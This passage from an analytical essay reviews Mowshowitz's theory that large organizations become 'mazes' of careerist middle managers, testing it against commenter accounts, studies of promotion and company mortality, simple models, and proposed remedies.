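A former middle manager at Google, commenting on Arnold's essay, described much the same mechanism from experience. Managers who spent their time coaching their staff made the organization more productive but did not advance, because nobody above them could tell that they were the cause. Their staff could tell, but were too junior for their opinions to count. To get ahead, managers had to seek out activities that senior people would notice. Company rules also restricted middle managers more than those above or below them, which made the job less appealing to anyone not seeking promotion.

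Another commenter's wife was a senior manager at a large non-profit where a vice-president seemed to have made up an entire program. The program brought in a thousandth of the projected revenue and left the organization about 25 percent short, but the vice-president kept the job.

Others had seen nothing like this. One commenter's father, a middle manager at a Fortune 500 corporation, worked shorter hours than the commenter did. He once refused to move his family for his job, and his employer still promoted him later. Another commenter, who had worked for about ten years at a company whose staff more than tripled to 10,000, found that managers mostly did reasonable things because playing politics was too much work. A senior software engineer at Google believed that the work that earned promotions there was valuable.

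The two accounts from Google are compatible, because colleagues can check whether an engineer's code works but have no similar test for a manager's coaching. Conditions also vary within companies. A commenter with friends at several large firms said each had some parts that sounded horrible and others that were fairly reasonable, and advised job seekers to look at the two or three levels of management above the job.

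Mowshowitz discounts reports from readers who see no maze, both because he doubts that the people who read him and comment are representative and because he thinks people in a maze often fail to see it. A random sample of managers would remove the first problem but not the second. If a manager who sees a maze counts as evidence for the theory, and one who doesn't is assumed to have missed it, no manager's testimony can count against the theory.

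Researchers could still test the theory with evidence that does not depend on what managers notice. They could check whether bad news reached the top of a company, or whether managers were promoted before the problems they left behind came to light.

The Peter Principle is the half-joking idea that people rise until they reach a job they are bad at. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2018), by the economists Benson, Li and Shue, used company records to study whom firms promote among sales workers at 214 firms. The version published in 2019 covers 131 firms and, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Peter Principle Tested* (2019), some 40,000 workers.

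The best salespeople were more likely to be promoted, but the better they had been at selling, the less they added as managers. Their subordinates' sales tended to fall, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *The Peter Principle Isn't Just Real, It's Costly* (2018). Firms gave too little weight to other observable traits that better predicted who would manage well. Benson and colleagues add that promoting top salespeople need not be a mistake, since the hope of promotion may make everyone sell more.

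The study gives Mowshowitz only limited support. It confirms that firms often fail to promote the people who would manage best, even when they have the information to do better. But these firms gave too much weight to sales results, which is nearly the opposite of promoting people for playing politics. The study also suggests that a company can fill up with poor managers even if none of them are careerists. However, sales are unusually easy to measure, and Mowshowitz expects politics to take over after several more promotions, among managers who have no sales figures of their own.

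## Maze levels: why they rise and whether large organizations are doomed

Mowshowitz uses the term maze level for how far an organization, or a whole society, has become a maze, but he gives no unit for it. The other 27 of his 37 claims mostly describe how this level changes over time. He argues that it rises inside almost every organization and seldom falls, and that the average stays tolerable only because newer organizations replace old ones. He adds that a society full of mazes protects them from failure, which weakens this process.

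### Rising levels and replacement

Opposing maze behaviors inside an organization takes time, money and attention, and it takes more of them the higher the maze level already is. Careerists keep pushing these behaviors even where doing so hurts them, because they expect the resistance to give way and stand to gain when it does. Mowshowitz thinks any department soon becomes a maze once supporters of mazes run it. He expects the damage to be permanent if the head of the organization is one of them.

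Mowshowitz concedes that a bold leader can occasionally lower an organization's maze level, usually by removing so many people that only the organization's name survives. A commenter described a partial attempt at a large company, where a new chief executive cut about ten management levels to eight. The commenter said employees could more easily work out whom to talk to, but too few people had left, and those comfortable with the old ways still held the company back.

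Mazes waste effort, so Mowshowitz expects them to fail more often than other organizations, at least while most of their customers, suppliers and investors are not mazes themselves. The organizations that replace them are usually small and start at a low maze level.

A made-up model shows how the two forces balance. Suppose that every organization's level rises by *r* points a year, and that new organizations at level zero replace a random share *d* of the old ones each year. If the average level is *L*, it gains *r* points a year from aging and loses *d* × *L* through replacement. It settles where the two are equal, at *L* = *r*/*d*. With *r* = 1, the average settles at 10 if 10 percent of organizations are replaced each year, and at 20 if 5 percent are. The average changes slowly, taking about 14 years to climb from 10 to 15 after replacement drops from 10 to 5 percent.

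Replacement does more good when it removes the worst mazes. If every organization lasted exactly ten years, newcomers would still replace a tenth of them each year, but the average maze level would be only 5, because none would get past 10.

Mowshowitz argues that once mazes become common, people used to them prefer to buy from other mazes, invest in them and make rules that favor them. Old organizations then survive on this support, and new ones start out more maze-like to attract it. He predicts that a nation in this condition will lose growth, slack and the ability to do anything new. He also claims that all of this is already happening.

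This kind of feedback can create a tipping point. Suppose replacement runs at 15 percent a year when the average level is zero, and falls by half a percentage point for each point the average rises. The average then settles at 10. If a shock pushes it to 18, it will drift back down, but above 20 replacement is too slow to offset the rise, and the average grows without limit. If replacement falls by only a tenth of a percentage point for each point, the average settles at 7 and the tipping point is at about 143. Mowshowitz does not estimate how strongly mazes protect one another, so we can't tell from his claims whether society is near such a point.

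Growth figures won't settle the question either. When a reader brought up China's rapid growth, Mowshowitz used invented numbers to explain that an economy losing 2 percent a year to mazes could still grow by 6 percent if it would otherwise have grown by 8.

### Do older organizations fail more often?

Daepp, Hamilton, West and Bettencourt, in *The mortality of companies* (2015), studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009. They found that companies had a half-life of about ten years, which means about 7 percent disappeared each year, and that a company's chance of disappearing hardly depended on its age. This resembles the random replacement in the model, but it counts against the idea that companies become more likely to fail as they age.

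The idea could still be right if age also brings experience, savings and loyal customers that make up for the politics. The study also counts mergers as deaths, but a company that disappears in a merger may keep most of its managers and gain a few layers above them, which is not the renewal Mowshowitz has in mind.

The evidence is mixed on whether new companies are replacing old ones more slowly. New firms made up a smaller share of all American firms in the 2010s than in the late 1970s, as Mowshowitz would expect, though slower growth of the workforce could also explain part of the decline. New companies still join the ranks of the largest. A commenter found that 11 of the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index, accounting for 44 percent of its weight, began after 1975.

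Managers tend to make up a larger share of the workforce as a society uses more energy, so industrial economies seem to need more hierarchy. But the number of managers is not evidence of what they had to do to get promoted.

Organizations might also decay without any politics. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, simulated a boss and an honest, obedient subordinate who slightly misunderstand each other. Because the boss has imperfect information, she asks imperfect questions, and the answers leave her knowing even less. In eight of ten runs of 100 decision rounds, she suddenly and permanently lost control of the work. In the other two, she lost control when the simulation ran longer.

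This result depends on the assumption that the quality of the answers falls more than proportionally with the quality of the questions. In an earlier version of the model, where the two fell in proportion, control varied but never collapsed. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn justified the change with old experiments on how people garble messages. They acknowledge that the model proves nothing by itself, but it offers another reason why an old company might lose touch with its work, so decline alone is not evidence that careerists have taken over.

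### Why replacement might have slowed

Mowshowitz lists ten reasons maze levels are higher than they used to be. One is that modern technology and production require larger organizations. He guesses this accounts for a substantial part of the rise, but less than half.

Several other factors protect large organizations from smaller rivals. Regulations often impose fixed costs. If complying with a rule costs every company $100,000, a company with one shop pays the full amount for that shop, while a chain of 100 pays $1,000 per shop. In the 2008 financial crisis, the American government rescued failing institutions or merged them into even larger ones. Buyers also choose established suppliers to avoid blame, even when a newcomer might be better. Mowshowitz adds that people increasingly accept rent-seeking, which means capturing existing wealth without creating any.

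Mowshowitz thinks big data and machine learning help organizations that already manage by numbers and have a lot of data. The remaining causes make people more willing to work in a maze. Schools train children to satisfy arbitrary demands, adults who move for work come to depend on colleagues for company, few people know what a maze is like before they join one, and existing mazes encourage more mazes.

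Mowshowitz admits he has not proved that maze levels have risen and relies on readers' own observations. His evidence includes an $850 bill for five minutes with a doctor and the price of kindergarten. The economist Alex Tabarrok had attributed such prices to the rising cost of skilled labor, an explanation Mowshowitz dismisses without a detailed answer. High prices could come from either protected profits or expensive labor, and we can't tell which from a single bill.

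One commenter thought rent-seeking, favorable laws, fewer disruptions and the real need for size were enough to explain most of the trend, and that the cultural causes were minor. If so, legal reforms could lower maze levels even if people's values didn't change first.

### What an organization can do

Mowshowitz concludes that large organizations are doomed to become mazes, but their leaders can influence how long it takes. A founder can keep the maze level low by making the culture a top priority and firing anyone who deceives colleagues or manipulates the measures of performance. This works for a while, but people have a reason to fake whatever a company rewards. If a company hires people who love its culture, for example, applicants will pretend to love it. Mowshowitz guesses that beyond about 150 people, roughly the number one person can know well, the founder is fighting a losing battle.

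In *Protecting Large Projects Against Mazedom*, he offers nine remedies for people who need a large organization anyway. The table shows the main ones.

| Remedy | What it is meant to block |
|---|---|
| Do fewer things and turn new products into separate companies | Growth that adds managers and makes every later change more expensive |
| Have fewer layers | Managers who deal with neither the workers nor the top |
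| Keep people responsible for the same area for longer | Managers who move on before their mistakes come to light |
| Hire and fire carefully | Careerists who bring in others like themselves |
| Promote by judgment, without fixed numerical criteria | Managers who manipulate the numbers |
| Avoid doing business with mazes | Customers and investors who reward maze behaviors |
| Start again from time to time | The slow rise that the other remedies only delay |

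Some of these remedies have obvious drawbacks. With six people reporting to each manager, 1,296 workers need four layers of managers. Three layers are enough if each manager has eleven people, but each person then gets only about half as much of their manager's time. Promoting people by judgment avoids relying on a badly chosen target, but it also makes favoritism easier. When a reader asked how to assess middle managers better, Mowshowitz said he had nothing great to suggest.

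For society as a whole, Mowshowitz suggests simpler regulation, fewer occupational licenses, and an end to subsidies and bailouts for large companies. He also wants to reform lawsuits and health insurance to make it easier to work for oneself. Most of these changes would speed up replacement. In the simple model, raising replacement from 5 to 10 percent lowers the average maze level as much as halving the rate at which levels rise. He is warier of breaking up large companies by force, because he regards the government as the biggest maze and expects it to pick its targets for political reasons.

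### The full alternative stack

Mowshowitz's most ambitious proposal, in *Create a Full Alternative Stack*, needs only one rich and determined funder. The funder would offer a contract to people who want to do useful work without having to impress mazes. They would give up all outside funding and all attempts to look successful to outsiders. In return, the funder would support their work and give them and their families lasting financial security, even if the results were disappointing, as long as they kept to the rules. Companies could also join, with funding agreed in advance and paid at milestones, if they promised never to go public or sell themselves to a maze. In its full form, the project would supply all its members' needs and have its own territory.

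Mowshowitz compares this to the MacArthur grant, then worth $625,000, but thinks a person needs about ten times as much for a lifetime of security. At that rate, funding 100 people would cost about $600 million.

Mowshowitz acknowledges the main difficulty, which is that once people know what the funder rewards, some will fake it. Published criteria are easy to game, while a funder who relies on personal judgment may end up paying for whatever feels good. Keeping the project small makes it easier to know everyone, but a small project still has to buy most things from outside.

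The contract also makes it very hard to leave. Members who have turned down other funding and stopped building a reputation elsewhere depend on a single funder, much as a manager with no prospects outside his company depends on his boss. Mowshowitz requires the funder not to exploit this, but a promise is weak protection, and his own account of competition suggests what might happen if the funder breaks it. Guaranteeing some money to anyone who leaves would make the plan safer.

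### Economies of scale and organizations that resist

Several commenters argued that a large organization can be worth having despite its waste. One pointed out that every army in the Second World War was something of a maze, but a smaller army would not have fought better.

A 1967 model by the economist Oliver Williamson, which van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn extended, helps show when this is true. Let *a* be the share of a boss's intentions that a subordinate carries out, *s* the number of subordinates per boss and *n* the number of levels, including the workers. The organization then has *s*^(*n*−1) workers, who do the useful work of (*as*)^(*n*−1) perfectly directed ones. If *a* = 0.9, *s* = 6 and *n* = 5, the 1,296 workers do the work of about 850. Split into 216 independent groups of six, each with one boss, they would do the work of about 1,166.

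Splitting up a large organization is better if small groups can do the same job, as they can in many kinds of consulting. It doesn't help with building an airliner, because 216 separate workshops would still need someone to make their parts fit together. Mowshowitz accepts that some work needs large organizations, but he and his critics disagree about how much, and neither side has measured it.

People who work for large companies also tend to earn more. The economist Tyler Cowen takes this as a sign that large companies make people more productive, while Mowshowitz thinks they have to pay extra because people dislike working there or expect a high-status job to pay well. He suggests that large companies can afford the higher wages because their profits are protected from competition. Comparing large and small companies in industries with little such protection would help decide between the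 two explanations.

Another commenter asked which large, stable organizations had resisted becoming mazes, and how, saying that without examples the argument was "just unconvincing words". Mowshowitz writes that he has seen his methods help but does not say where. In the closing post he asks others to study Boeing, which he suspects quickly became much more of a maze, and Apple, where the maze level may have fallen after Steve Jobs returned.

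One reader, a teacher, described a poor, underfunded school whose principal hired unconventional people who cared about teaching, and regularly defied the district's bureaucracy to do what was right for the students. Another reader, with friends or relatives at General Motors, IBM and the US Navy, reported that middle managers there dealt with politics but also did rewarding work. All three organizations are more than a century old, so they should be among the worst if levels always rise with age. These are second-hand impressions, but they suggest that levels may stop rising well below those in Jackall's worst stories.

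### What happened to the company man

*Quick Thoughts on Immoral Mazes* challenges the claim that mazes are spreading. Large companies dominated American life in the 1950s and 1960s, and their employees often dressed alike and expected to stay for life. Since then, people have changed jobs more often, start-ups have multiplied, and musicians have become less dependent on big record labels. These changes should have made mazes easier to avoid.

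A commenter replied that the change had made matters worse. Until about 1970, companies usually promoted managers from the ranks, so even those in the middle remembered doing the work. Now companies often hire managers with business degrees who move freely between industries. Many have never made anything their company sells, and they carry the habits of one company to the next. Start-ups employ few people, and the ones that succeed grow into hierarchies. Even casual dress may encourage office politics, since a vague demand to fit in is easier to manipulate than a dress code.

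The essayist found the point about a separate managerial career persuasive and conceded that it might outweigh the other changes. But frequent job changes also show that managers can leave, which weakens the claim that they are trapped in super-perfect competition. Mowshowitz's argument requires that individual managers lose a lot by leaving, while the commenter's requires that they move easily. Both could be true if managers can move between mazes but struggle to find any other kind of work.

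Researchers could test the commenter's explanation by comparing companies that promote from within to similar companies that hire managers from outside. If the explanation is right, bad news should reach the top more reliably in the companies that promote from within.

### Supporters and status

*The Dictator's Handbook*, by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, offers a different explanation of why organizations serve their leaders, based on how many supporters a leader must satisfy to stay in power. A leader with $100 million to spend can give ten supporters $10 million each, but 100,000 supporters would get only $1,000 each. If the same money could instead pay for improvements worth $2,000 to each supporter, a leader who needs 100,000 supporters would do better to make the improvements, while one who needs ten would still hand out the money.

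*Quick Thoughts on Immoral Mazes* points out that this theory and Mowshowitz's disagree about tall hierarchies whose leaders answer to many people. According to *The Dictator's Handbook*, a democratic government can have many layers and still serve the public fairly well, because voters can remove the person at the top. Mowshowitz expects the layers to cause damage anyway. One commenter observes that career officials keep their posts when presidents change. This favors Mowshowitz's view, because pressure from voters may then not reach the middle of the hierarchy. A fair test would compare companies with the same number of layers, some with chief executives elected by all employees and others with chief executives who answer to a small board.

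In *Why Large Bureaucratic Organizations?*, John Wentworth (2024) argues that hierarchies grow because managers enjoy having people below them. He starts from animal studies. In one, researchers moved 11 male rhesus monkeys, one after another, into an established group, and only two ended up above its lowest-ranking member. If human newcomers also enter near the bottom, a manager can raise his standing by hiring people, and he will keep hiring until the budget runs out. His boss also gains standing by ranking above someone with a large staff.

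Wentworth thinks such companies survive competition because many have money to spare, for instance from a monopoly or from customers who can't judge what they are buying. The first commenter objected that Walmart had grown by offering lower prices and a wider selection than small shops. Another noted that chief executives, unlike the monkeys, often start at the top when they move to a new company. Wentworth says he is not very confident in the model, and his evidence on animals is much stronger than his evidence on what motivates managers.

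Wentworth's explanation and Mowshowitz's could both be true, since a manager who hires for status also creates the layers in which politics flourishes. But Wentworth gives no reason for a company that stays the same size to get worse, whereas Mowshowitz expects its maze level to keep rising as careerists promote one another. Companies whose headcount and number of layers have barely changed in twenty years would be a good test of who is right.
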